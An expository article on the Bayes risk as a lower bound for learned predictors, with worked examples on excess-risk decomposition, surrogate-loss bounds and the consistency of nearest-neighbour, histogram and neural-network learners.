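# The Bayes Risk as a Benchmark for Learned Predictors

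## What is the Bayes risk, and why can no predictor beat it?

The Bayes risk is the lowest average loss that any predictor can achieve on a prediction task. It depends on the task, so it is the same for a linear model, a nearest-neighbour rule and a large neural network, as long as they all receive the same inputs. It is usually above zero because the inputs rarely determine the answer. Two patients with identical test results can have different diseases, and the same opening words can lead to many different sentences. Researchers use the Bayes risk as a benchmark for learned predictors. An error rate of 5% is nearly optimal when the best possible rate is 4.9%, but mediocre when it is zero.

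### Distribution, predictor, loss and risk

A data distribution is a probability law that generates pairs (X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the target, the thing to predict. A predictor is any function f from inputs to outputs, and its output can be a number, a class or a set of probabilities. A loss ℓ is a number that scores an output against the target that in fact occurred, with lower numbers for better outputs. The risk of f is its expected loss on a new pair from the distribution:

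R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

*The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Berner, Grohs and colleagues, 2021) defines the Bayes risk as the smallest value of R(f) over all functions from inputs to outputs, with no limit on the size of f, the time it takes to compute, or the data needed to find it. A function that attains this minimum is a Bayes predictor. Writing one down requires full knowledge of the data distribution. People have that knowledge for tasks they built themselves but almost never for real data, where they must estimate the Bayes risk instead.

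*A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, 1996) gives the example of predicting whether a student will pass a course from the number of hours x the student studies each week. The probability of passing is x/(c + x) for some constant c. If c is 10 hours, students who study 10 hours a week pass with probability 1/2, and students who study 30 hours pass with probability 3/4. A predictor that receives only the hours cannot tell which of the 30-hour students will fail.

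### The best output at each input

The risk is an average loss that we can compute in two stages, first over the targets that occur with a given input x, then over the inputs. A predictor's output at one input doesn't constrain its output at another, so we can minimise the risk by minimising the inner average at each x separately. The Bayes predictor does this, and no predictor can beat it because none can have a lower average loss at any input. The best output at each x depends on the loss function.

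Take squared loss, (a − Y)² for an output a, and write m(x) for the conditional mean of Y, its average among cases with input x. Then

E[(a − Y)² | X = x] = (a − m(x))² + Var(Y | X = x)

because the cross term contains the average of Y − m(x), which is zero. The variance does not depend on a, so the best output is m(x), and the Bayes risk is the average conditional variance, E[Var(Y | X)]. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the best number for a 30-hour student is 0.75, and its expected squared loss is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875.

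Classification error assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong class and 0 to the right one. An output a is wrong with probability 1 − P(Y = a | X = x), so the Bayes predictor chooses the most probable class. The Bayes risk, also called the Bayes error for this loss, is the average over inputs of one minus the largest class probability. For the 30-hour student, the best output is "pass", which is wrong a quarter of the time. Devroye and colleagues show that with two classes, choosing the less probable one at an input where the other has probability η adds 2η − 1 to the error there, or 0.5 for this student. Guessing at random in proportion to the class probabilities does not reduce the error either. Someone who predicts "pass" for a random three quarters of 30-hour students is wrong 37.5% of the time.

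Under log loss the output is a probability q(y) for every possible target, and the loss is −log q(y) for the target y that occurs. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Writing p for the true conditional distribution at x,

E[−log q(Y) | X = x] = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) is the entropy of p, a measure of how spread out it is, and D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p. The divergence is never negative. Since the logarithm is concave, −D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(q(y)/p(y)) is at most log Σ q(y) ≤ log 1 = 0. The divergence is zero only when q equals p, so the Bayes predictor outputs the true conditional distribution, and the Bayes risk is the conditional entropy H(Y | X). At 30 hours of study, the conditional entropy is 0.811 bits.

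This bound applies to the average loss over the distribution. On a finite test set, a predictor can score below the Bayes risk by luck, and a near-optimal predictor often will if the test set is small.

### What the floor depends on

The Bayes risk is defined only for a given loss, distribution and set of input features. If the students' hours spread evenly from 0 to 40, the Bayes risk is 0.202 under squared loss, 0.306 under classification error and 0.852 bits under log loss. These values describe the same population and the same state of information, but they are not comparable with one another. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) derives from decision theory that the loss for a decision likewise determines the measure of uncertainty, which is variance for one loss and Shannon entropy for another.

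The Bayes risk can change with the distribution of the inputs even when the relation between input and target stays the same. Devroye and colleagues imagine an army school where every student must study exactly c = 10 hours. Everyone then has an even chance of passing, and the Bayes risk rises from 0.306 to 0.5. The best rule is still to predict a pass above 10 hours and a failure otherwise, but for these students it does no better than guessing.

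The choice of features has the largest practical effect on the Bayes risk. In another example from the same book, a student passes exactly when T + B + E is below 7, where T is the average number of hours of television, B is the number of beers a day, and E is a catch-all for laziness and learning difficulties. The three quantities are independent, each with an exponential distribution of mean 1. Without any of them, the best predictor always predicts a pass and is wrong with probability 0.0296. Knowing T lowers the Bayes error to 0.0224, and knowing both T and B lowers it to 0.0200. Knowing all three lowers it to zero, so the remaining 0.0200 came entirely from not knowing E. Whether the outcome is "random" therefore depends on which features the predictor receives.

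An extra feature can never raise the Bayes risk, because a predictor can ignore it. It may not lower the risk either: a feature independent of everything else has no effect, and in the student example, knowing T and B separately is no better than knowing their sum T + B. Xu and Raginsky (2020) prove the general form for any loss in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*: if U carries information about Y only through V, then the Bayes risk of predicting Y from U is at least as large as that of predicting it from V. Compressing, blurring or summarising the inputs can therefore raise the Bayes risk but cannot lower it.

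What counts as a feature is not always obvious. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) considers a model that predicts severe brain injury from whether the patient takes anticoagulants. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to report any medication, so a blank in that field is a sign of injury. A model that uses the blank as evidence estimates a different conditional probability from one that ignores it, and each has its own optimum.

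A language model's user can change the features by rewording the prompt. If the prompt is "Who won the race?", the model has to spread its probability over the winners of many races. Naming the race removes much of that uncertainty without changing the model. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov et al., 2026) splits the Bayes risk of a vague prompt into the expected reduction from learning what the user meant and the risk that would remain afterwards. People often call the Bayes risk "irreducible", and no change to the model can lower it, but a change to the question can.

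### The floor for a learner with limited data

A learner has only n examples drawn from the distribution, so even if it uses them perfectly, it will usually do worse than a predictor that knows the distribution. Judging the learner fairly requires a different lower bound on risk, which depends on an assumption about which distributions the examples might come from.

Suppose the distribution belongs to a family with parameters θ, and θ comes from a known probability distribution, the prior. In each round of the task, we draw θ from the prior, then draw n training examples D and a new pair (x, y) from the distribution with that θ. The finite-data Bayes risk is the lowest risk, averaged over all these draws, that any rule can attain when it receives D and x but not θ.

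No new derivation is necessary, since the training data are just one more input. The argument of the previous pages goes through with p(y | x, D) in place of p(y | x). Two steps give this distribution. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior, the probability of each parameter value given the data:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) p(D | θ)

Averaging the forecasts of all parameter values with these weights gives the posterior predictive:

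p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The optimal output is the posterior predictive under log loss, its most probable class under classification error, and its mean under squared loss. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) also derives the squared-loss result for a linear model with Gaussian noise.

The finite-data Bayes risk never rises as n grows, because each new example acts as another feature. It also never falls below the Bayes risk for known θ, averaged over the prior, because someone who knows θ gains nothing from D. Xu and Raginsky prove both statements for every loss. They also show that under log loss, the difference between the two risks equals a mutual information, which is the average number of bits about the next target that one would still gain by learning θ after seeing the data.

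Papers use "Bayes risk" for different quantities. Xu and Raginsky use it for the lowest achievable risk with n examples, and call the lowest achievable risk with known parameters the "fundamental limit". Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, use "Bayes risk" for the lowest achievable risk with known parameters. Nokleby and Beirami (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Bayes Risk Lower Bounds for Realizable Models*, give every learning rule a Bayes risk, which is its loss averaged over the prior and the data, and call the value with known parameters the "oracle" Bayes risk. Catoire and colleagues define Bayes risk as the lowest risk within a chosen family of forecasters, so the best straight line would attain the "Bayes risk" of linear models even where a curve does far better. The plainest convention is to say "Bayes risk" when the distribution is known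 and the predictor is unrestricted, and "finite-data Bayes risk" when the parameters come from a prior and the predictor has n examples.

### A coin with one of two biases

A coin with an unknown bias illustrates both floors. Its probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 and stays the same for the whole sequence of tosses. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses this coin as a test task for small neural networks because the optimal predictor is easy to write down.

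For someone who knows the bias, the expected log loss on each toss is the entropy of a 0.2/0.8 split, −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 0.722 bits. This is the Bayes risk, and it is the same for either coin and for every toss.

A predictor that doesn't know the coin's bias gives heads the prior average probability on the first toss, (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5, so its expected loss is 1 bit. If the coin lands heads, the posterior probability that it is the 0.8 coin rises from 0.5 to 0.8, because that coin was four times as likely to land heads. The posterior predictive probability of another head is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the entropy of a 0.68/0.32 split is 0.904 bits. Tails leads to the same entropy with the two probabilities swapped, so the finite-data Bayes risk after one example is 0.904 bits.

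The mixture forecast of 0.68 is not the bias of either coin. Forecasting 0.8, the bias of the likelier coin, gives a higher average loss, 0.962 bits compared with 0.904 for the mixture. Nokleby and Beirami argue more generally that committing to a single parameter estimate is usually not optimal, even though most of machine learning does so.

| Loss | Bias known | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
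| Log loss (bits) | 0.722 | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.855 |
| Squared loss | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.218 | 0.202 |
| Classification error | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.320 | 0.320 |

The classification row has the same value for tosses 2 and 3. A second observation either agrees with the first, which leaves the best guess unchanged, or cancels it, which makes both faces equally likely. It sharpens the probabilities without improving the best choice of face. The cancelling case also shows that more data help only on average. After a head and a tail, the posterior is back at 0.5, and the expected log loss on the next toss is again one bit.

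Regret is the expected extra log loss compared with a predictor that knows the parameters of the source. (Paplhám and colleagues use the word for other losses too.) The optimal learner's regret is 0.278 bits on the first toss, 0.182 on the second and 0.133 on the third. Its total regret stays below 1 bit however long the sequence is, because identifying the coin takes only 1 bit of information. Since even the optimal learner has positive regret, Genewein and colleagues distinguish regret from excess log loss over the best predictor that does not know the bias. The optimal learner's excess log loss is zero.

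The finite-data floor is an average over the prior, so a predictor can have a lower loss on some of the coins. One that always forecasts 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.722 bits per toss on the 0.8 coin, starting from the first toss. On the other coin its expected loss is 1.922 bits per toss, so its average is 1.322 bits, which is worse than always forecasting 0.5.

### Well-specified and misspecified models

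The calculation above used the right family of coins and the right prior. A Bayesian model is well-specified if its family and prior are the ones that generate the data. A class of predictors with no prior is well-specified if it contains the Bayes predictor. Otherwise, the model or class is misspecified.

Some misspecification has little effect. A model that starts from a uniform prior over all biases between 0 and 1 has the wrong prior for this source, but after one head it forecasts 2/3, close to the 0.68 that the correct prior gives, and its forecasts approach the true bias as tosses accumulate. The error is lasting if the model allows only biases of 0.4 and 0.6. On a coin with bias 0.8, its posterior settles on 0.6, the nearer of the two, and its loss approaches 0.854 bits per toss. This is 0.132 bits above the Bayes risk of 0.722, and the gap remains however long the sequence runs.

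## What does the gap between a learned predictor and the Bayes risk consist of?

Researchers break down a predictor's excess risk by input, to find where it does worse than the Bayes predictor, and by cause, to find what would improve it.

### Excess risk at each input

The formulas for the best output at each input also give the cost of any other output. Under squared loss, every predictor's risk includes the conditional variance, so the variance cancels when we subtract the Bayes risk R*. With m(x) again the conditional mean,

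R(f) − R* = E[(f(X) − m(X))²]

The excess risk is the mean squared distance between the predictor and the conditional mean. Under log loss the entropy cancels instead, leaving the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the forecast q from the true conditional distribution p:

R(q) − R* = E[D(p(·|X) ‖ q(·|X))]

For classification with two classes, let η(x) be the probability of the positive class at x. Since choosing the less probable class adds |2η(x) − 1| to the error at x, this is the extra error wherever a classifier f disagrees with the Bayes classifier f*. Elsewhere the extra error is zero. Writing 1{·} for a quantity that is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise,

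R(f) − R* = E[|2η(X) − 1| · 1{f(X) ≠ f*(X)}]

Berner and colleagues state the squared-loss and classification identities together as a lemma.

Differing from the Bayes classifier adds little error where the two classes are almost equally likely. For the students whose hours are spread evenly from 0 to 40, the Bayes classifier predicts a pass above 10 hours. A classifier that predicts a pass only above 12 hours gives a different prediction for 5% of the students, but its error is only 0.0023 higher, because those students pass with probabilities between 0.50 and 0.55.

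Calculating an excess risk requires the true conditional distribution, but two predictors can be compared without it because the Bayes risk cancels when one excess risk is subtracted from the other. A large test set can therefore show which of two models is closer to the optimum, but not how close either one is.

### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

A training method chooses from some class F of predictors, such as all straight lines, or all functions that one neural network can compute with different weights. Let f_F be the predictor in F with the lowest risk, and f_n the one with the lowest average loss on the n training examples. The training algorithm may stop before it reaches f_n, so let f̂ be the predictor that it returns. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, write the excess risk as a sum of three differences, each averaged over possible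 training sets:

R(f̂) − R* = [R(f_F) − R*] + [R(f_n) − R(f_F)] + [R(f̂) − R(f_n)]

From left to right, these are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. They typically respond to changes in training as follows.

| Change | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimisation error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer class | falls | rises | varies | rises |
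| More examples | unchanged | falls | varies | rises |
| More exact training | unchanged | unchanged | falls | rises |

When examples are scarce and computing time is plentiful, one can train until the optimisation error is negligible, which leaves only the choice of how rich to make the class. When time is the limit, less exact training can lower the total error because it leaves time to process more examples. Bottou and Bousquet analyse this tradeoff for linear models with convex losses. Gradient descent uses all n examples at every step, while stochastic gradient descent uses one random example. To bring the training loss within ρ of its minimum, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to log(1/ρ), and stochastic gradient descent a number proportional to 1/ρ. But each stochastic step takes 1/n as much computation, so on large training sets stochastic gradient descent reaches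 a given excess risk sooner, even though it is the worse optimiser.

Much of the theory uses the same names for different quantities. Berner and colleagues and Jiao, Wu and colleagues (*Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, 2026) both measure optimisation error as a difference in training loss. In place of the estimation error, they use twice the largest difference between risk and training loss for any predictor in the class. The three terms then add up to an upper bound on the excess risk, which can be much larger than the excess risk itself. Jiao and colleagues also point out that many analyses assume an optimisation error of zero. The guarantees they present for all three errors together apply to a special architecture, many small networks in parallel, trained with a constrained form of gradient descent. Their survey also qualifies the idea that a richer class raises the estimation error,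 because limiting the size of the weights can control the statistical error even in a network with more parameters than examples.

The meaning of "excess risk" also varies. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) uses the term for what remains after subtracting both the Bayes risk and the approximation error, so a model with zero "excess risk" in this sense could still be far from the Bayes risk. When a prior over tasks is known, as in many experiments on in-context learning, the Bayes gap excludes the part of the excess risk that no learner with n examples could avoid.

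### A straight line fitted to a parabola

Let x be uniform on [−1, 1], and let y be x² plus noise with mean zero and variance 0.25. The Bayes predictor is the parabola x², and the Bayes risk is 0.25. Suppose we fit a straight line by least squares. Because the parabola is symmetric, the best slope is zero, and the best intercept is the average of x², which is 1/3. The best line is flat, and the squared-loss identity gives its excess risk:

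E[(X² − 1/3)²] = E[X⁴] − 1/9 = 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45 ≈ 0.089

This is the approximation error. A line fitted to n examples also differs from the best line by chance. The standard large-sample formula for least squares gives a resulting estimation error of about (0.5 + 8/35)/n, or 0.73/n. The 0.5 is the noise variance times the number of fitted coefficients, which is two. The 8/35 comes from the curvature, which scatters the points around the best line as extra noise would, so misspecification increases the estimation error as well as the approximation error.

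| Examples | Line: approximation error | Line: estimation error | Line: excess risk | Parabola: excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0889 | 0.0073 | 0.0962 | 0.0075 |
| 1,000 | 0.0889 | 0.0007 | 0.0896 | 0.0008 |
| 10,000 | 0.0889 | 0.0001 | 0.0890 | 0.0001 |

Only the estimation error falls with more training data. Even at 100 examples, approximation error makes up 92% of the line's gap to the Bayes risk, so collecting more data would barely help.

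The last column is for a fitted parabola, a + bx + cx². This class is well-specified, so its approximation error is zero, and its estimation error is about 0.75/n. Adding more terms does not help here. The class of fourth-degree polynomials also contains the Bayes predictor, but fitting one to 100 examples gives an excess risk of about 0.013, because it has five coefficients to estimate instead of three.

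A misspecified class can still be the better choice when data are limited. If the true curve were x²/10, the line's approximation error would be only 0.0009. With 100 examples, the line's excess risk would be about 0.006, lower than the parabola's 0.0075. The parabola would have the lower excess risk beyond about 280 examples.

Least squares has an exact solution, so the optimisation error has been zero so far. Suppose we instead use gradient descent with step size 0.1, starting from a slope and intercept of zero. With unlimited data, each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to the best intercept. The optimisation error is 0.0013 after 10 steps and about 0.00001 after 20.

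Under Bottou and Bousquet's definition, the optimisation error can be negative, because the line with the lowest training loss rarely has the lowest risk. With 100 examples, stopping after 20 steps gives an average risk roughly 0.0015 lower than the exact fit, because the slope starts at its best value, zero, and after 20 steps has moved only about three quarters of the way to the noisy least-squares slope.

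### Why gaps in different losses need not match

A predictor can be optimal under one loss and poor under another. Suppose the positive class has probability 0.8 for half of the inputs and 0.2 for the other half. The table compares three forecasters that always tell the two groups apart but report the wrong probabilities. Each predicts the class it gives the higher probability.

| Forecast where the truth is 0.8 / 0.2 | Excess classification error | Excess squared loss | Excess log loss (bits) |
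|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 / 0.49 | 0 | 0.084 | 0.261 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.618 |
| 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.6 | 0.096 | 0.296 |

Suppose the true probability of the positive class is 0.8. Forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 both have zero excess error, because the chosen class depends only on which side of 0.5 the forecast falls. But expected squared loss is lower for 0.99, while expected log loss is lower for 0.51. Moving the forecast from 0.51 to 0.49 hardly changes either loss, yet it raises the excess error from zero to 0.6.

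Most classifiers learn by minimising a surrogate loss, which is easier to minimise than the error rate. Minimising the number of training errors directly is computationally intractable for many useful classes of classifiers. The surrogate adds another possible source of error, because getting close to the lowest possible surrogate risk helps classification only if it implies that the error rate is close to the Bayes risk.

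### The surrogate-loss bound

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, give the exact worst-case relation between the two gaps. They label the classes +1 and −1 and let a classifier output a real-valued score f(x), whose sign is the predicted class. The surrogate loss is φ(y f(x)) for some function φ, so it depends on whether the score has the right sign and how large it is. Let R_φ(f) be the expected surrogate loss and R_φ* its minimum over all functions. Then

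ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ*

where ψ is a function that depends only on φ. To find it, consider a single input with positive-class probability η. Let H(η) be the lowest expected surrogate loss that any score can achieve there, and H⁻(η) the lowest that a score with the wrong sign can achieve. The difference H⁻(η) − H(η) is the least that a wrong prediction adds to the surrogate risk. Writing θ = |2η − 1| for the amount that it adds to the classification error, ψ(θ) is the largest convex function that never exceeds this difference.

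The proof starts from the classification identity, in which the excess error is the average of |2η(X) − 1| over the inputs where the predictor has the wrong sign, counting zero elsewhere. Because ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, applying ψ to this average gives at most the average of ψ(|2η(X) − 1|) over the same inputs, again counting zero elsewhere. The expected surrogate loss exceeds its minimum by at least ψ(|2η(X) − 1|) at each of these inputs, and it cannot be below its minimum at the others. The excess surrogate risk is therefore at least ψ of the excess error.

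For a convex surrogate, ψ(θ) simplifies to φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2). In the table below, h is the binary entropy in bits, and the logistic loss of a score α is the log loss of the forecast 1/(1 + e^(−α)).

| Surrogate | φ(α) | ψ(θ) | Largest excess error when the surrogate gap is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(1 − α, 0) | θ | 0.010 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(1 − α, 0)² | θ² | 0.100 |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + e^(−α)) | 1 − h((1 + θ)/2) | 0.118 |
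| Exponential | e^(−α) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.141 |

A predictor with an excess log loss of only 0.01 bits can have an excess error of nearly 12 percentage points. This happens when η is 0.559 at every input and the forecast is always just below 0.5, so the predictor always chooses the less likely class. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no better bound on excess error in terms of excess log loss is possible.

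A stronger bound holds when η is rarely close to 1/2. If η is never between 0.2 and 0.8, for example, every wrong prediction adds at least 0.278 bits to the log loss. A log-loss gap of 0.01 bits then allows an excess error of at most 0.022.

The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, has the simplest conversion, but the score that minimises it is either +1 or −1, which shows which class is more likely but not how likely it is. The bound therefore works in only one direction, and a classifier with no excess error may have no usable probabilities.

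Some surrogates have no useful bound. A convex φ has one exactly when its derivative at zero exists and is negative. Bartlett and colleagues give a counterexample that equals e^(−2α) for scores α up to zero and e^(−α) above, so it has a kink at zero and no derivative there. When η is between 1/3 and 2/3, the score that minimises the expected loss is zero, which does not indicate which class is more likely.

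Even a good surrogate does not remove the approximation error. R_φ* is the minimum surrogate risk over all functions, so a restricted class can leave a surrogate gap that more data cannot close. The bound then allows the excess error to persist.

### Measuring the parts separately

The line's test loss falls from about 0.346 at 100 examples towards a plateau of 0.339 as the training set grows. The excess over 0.339 is estimation error, and the plateau is the Bayes risk plus the approximation error. Someone who didn't know the true curve could not separate these two using the line's results, because a truly linear relation with noise variance 0.339 would give almost the same learning curve. Fitting a parabola would reveal the approximation error by lowering the plateau to 0.25. If a richer class brings no improvement on real data, the plateau may still be above the Bayes risk, because some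 other class might do better. Optimisation error is difficult to measure for neural networks because the lowest possible training loss is often unknown.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, attempt a finer division for classifiers that may abstain. Such a classifier gives each input a confidence score and answers only the highest-scoring fraction c, called its coverage. Rabanser and Papernot compare its accuracy on those inputs with that of an oracle that accepts all the correct answers before any wrong ones. If the classifier's overall accuracy is a, the oracle's accuracy is 1 up to coverage a, and a/c beyond it. This is a stricter benchmark than the Bayes risk, because the oracle is given the outcome of each random label. If every label can be predicted correctly with probability 0.8 at best, no real system can exceed 80% accuracy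 at half coverage, but the oracle has 100%.

They bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

- Bayes noise, the Bayes error averaged over the accepted inputs.
- Approximation error, intended as the cost of differing from the Bayes classifier on those inputs.
- Ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs.
- Statistical noise from a finite test set.
- A remainder for imperfect optimisation and for differences between training and test data.

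The approximation term is broader than Bottou and Bousquet's approximation error. It compares the learned classifier with the Bayes classifier, so it also includes the effects of limited training data and imperfect training.

The formula for this term also needs correcting. It averages |η_h(x) − η(x)|, where η_h(x) is the probability that the classifier's answer is correct. When the classifier answers "positive", η_h equals η and the term is zero, even if the answer is usually wrong. Suppose η is 0.1 everywhere and the classifier always answers "positive". At 10% coverage the oracle's accuracy is 1 and the classifier's is 0.1, so the gap is 0.9. The Bayes noise is 0.1 and the approximation and ranking terms are both zero, so the stated bound is 0.1, which is less than the gap.

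Replacing the term with disagreement weighted by |2η − 1|, as in the classification identity, gives 0.8 and restores the bound. The Bayes noise and the corrected term then bound the gap without a ranking term. A poor ranking already raises the error on the accepted inputs, so adding the ranking error counts it twice. Averaging the other two terms over the inputs with the highest η_h, instead of the accepted inputs, would avoid the double counting.

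Rabanser and Papernot conclude from their experiments that each component of the gap can be measured individually, but concede that interactions between components make it hard to divide the gap uniquely among them. Most of the experiments change one condition and measure the whole gap, averaged over all coverages. When they replaced the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's language model Gemma 3 with the 12-billion-parameter version, the gap on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 0.107 to 0.082. They attribute the drop to lower approximation error, but a larger model may also rank its answers better.

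To test the effect of Bayes noise, the MMLU questions were sorted by how well people and language models agreed on them. The smaller model's gap was 0.018 on the quarter with the most agreement and 0.316 on the quarter with the least. Disagreement can come from ambiguous questions or from questions whose definite answer is hard to find, but only the ambiguity is Bayes noise.

Their test of temperature scaling is better controlled. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a constant, which changes its confidence but never its chosen class, so any change in the gap must come from the ranking. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it made the probabilities more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the gap, but averaging can change the answers as well as their order, so the reduction does not measure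 ranking error alone.

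## Can a learning method reach the Bayes risk with unlimited data?

Some learning methods, including the nearest-neighbour vote, one of the simplest classifiers, approach the Bayes risk on every data distribution as the training set grows. But there is no guarantee of how fast any method approaches the Bayes risk without an assumption about the relation between inputs and targets.

### Consistency

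A learning method turns each training set of n examples into a predictor f_n. The method is consistent for a distribution if its risk, averaged over training sets, converges to the Bayes risk:

E[R(f_n)] → R* as n → ∞

A learning method is universally consistent if its risk converges to the Bayes risk as the amount of data grows, for every distribution. For squared loss, the usual definition excludes distributions on which always predicting zero has infinite risk.

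The requirement covers some very strange distributions. Devroye and colleagues describe one in which X is a uniform random number between 0 and 1 half the time, and otherwise a fraction drawn from a list of all the fractions in that range, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The label is 1 for fractions and 0 for irrational numbers, so the Bayes risk is zero, although every interval contains numbers of both kinds. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is consistent here, because any given fraction eventually appears in the training set, and almost all the training examples near a typical irrational number are irrational. The second reason holds because a few fractions account for nearly all the fraction draws.

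### Stone's theorem

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training inputs closest to x and predicts the majority class among them. In 1977 Charles Stone proved that it is universally consistent for inputs of any finite dimension if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. This was the first proof of universal consistency for any method.

The share of positive labels among the neighbours estimates η(x), the probability of the positive class at x. If the neighbours lie far from x, their class probabilities may differ from those at x. Shrinking k/n, the fraction of the data used in the vote, brings the neighbours ever closer to x as n grows. But k must also grow, because a vote among few neighbours is noisy. The variance of the share is at most 1/(4k), which falls to zero as k increases. Setting k to the square root of n meets both conditions, so the vote uses 100 neighbours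 out of 10,000 examples and 1,000 out of a million. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) points out that every input gets the same prediction when k = n, and that the classifier overfits when k = 1.

Nearby inputs help only if they have similar class probabilities, but η may jump everywhere, as it does for the fractions. Stone's proof therefore replaces η with a continuous function that differs from it very little on average. The neighbours could still fall mostly where the two functions differ, but a geometric lemma limits this. Each training point can be among the k nearest neighbours of at most Ck other training points, where C is a constant that depends on the dimension. The lemma relies on Euclidean geometry, and *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (2020) examines which other distances allow the same conclusion.

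If k stays fixed while n grows, the k nearest neighbours still get closer to x, but their vote stays noisy. The table gives results from formulas by Devroye and colleagues for two cases. The less likely class has probability 0.1 at every input in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

| k | Limiting error when R* = 0.1 | Limiting error when R* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.122 | 0.470 |
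| 5 | 0.107 | 0.463 |
| 25 | 0.100 | 0.431 |
| 101 | 0.100 | 0.404 |

A larger k is not always better when n is finite. Suppose the two classes are equally common and occupy two balls that are far apart. Using one neighbour gives the wrong answer only if all n training examples came from the other class, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. Using three also fails when just one example came from the right class, so the error is (n + 1)/2ⁿ. With 10 examples, the errors are about 0.001 and 0.011.

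### The Cover–Hart bound

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 that, with enough data, predicting the label of the single nearest neighbour has a risk within a factor of two of the Bayes risk. Let r(x), the Bayes error at x, be the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). With enough data, the nearest neighbour is so close to x that its label behaves like an independent draw from the class probabilities at x. The prediction is wrong when this label differs from the true label at x, which happens with probability 2r(x)(1 − r(x)). Guessing at random in proportion to the class probabilities gives the same error.

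The average of r(X) is R*, and the average of r(X)² is R*² plus the variance of r(X). The limiting error of the nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore

R_NN = E[2r(X)(1 − r(X))] = 2R*(1 − R*) − 2Var(r(X))

Since a variance is never negative, R_NN is at most 2R*(1 − R*). R_NN is also at least R*, because r(x) is at most 1/2, so 2r(x)(1 − r(x)) is at least r(x).

If R* is 0.1, the nearest-neighbour error ends up between 0.1 and 0.18. It is 0.18 when every input has the same 10% noise, and 0.1 when a fifth of the inputs are equally likely to have either label and the rest have certain labels. Cover and Hart assumed that the inputs have a density and that both it and η are continuous almost everywhere. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave two short proofs without either assumption. The inequality also gives a lower bound on an unknown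 R* from a measured nearest-neighbour error.

### Fixed classes and growing classes

A fixed parametric class, such as all straight lines, can reach the Bayes risk R* only if it contains the Bayes predictor or predictors whose risk is arbitrarily close to R*.

The histogram classifier, a simple example, divides the inputs into cells of equal width and predicts the majority class in each. For the students whose hours are spread evenly from 0 to 40, the Bayes classifier changes its prediction at 10 hours. Even with unlimited data, using three cells leaves an excess error of 0.0063 because no cell boundary is at 10 hours. Four cells happen to have a boundary at exactly 10 hours, so the excess error falls to zero, but with five cells it rises to 0.0027.

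When the right boundary isn't known in advance, the number of cells can grow with the data. Devroye and colleagues prove that the histogram classifier is universally consistent if the cell width h shrinks to zero while nhᵈ grows without limit, where n is the number of examples and d is the number of input dimensions. Shrinking the cells removes the approximation error. The quantity nhᵈ is roughly the number of examples per cell, and its growth removes the estimation error.

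### Neural networks

A neural network of fixed size is also a parametric class, but larger networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. The approximation error can therefore vanish if the network grows with the data. Consistency then depends on how the network is trained. *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (2021) proves that gradient descent can bring the risk of a network with one hidden layer arbitrarily close to the Bayes risk if training stops early enough. The proof uses a convex surrogate loss, and the surrogate-loss bound extends the result to classification error.

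*On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate* (Drews and Kohler, 2022) proves universal consistency under squared loss for deep networks with far more parameters than examples. Each network combines many small parallel networks, and the proof requires a suitable random initialisation, a small step size and slightly more steps than the reciprocal of the step size. *Analysis of the expected L₂ error of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2023) proves the same for bounded inputs without regularisation, but the number of small networks must grow faster than n^(2d+2), where n is the number of examples and d the number of inputs. For 1,000 examples with two inputs, n^(2d+2) is 10¹⁸. Among so many random networks, some already compute useful features, and training only has to find weights for combining them. The paper calls this "representation guessing"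 instead of representation learning, so the theorem does little to explain networks of ordinary size.

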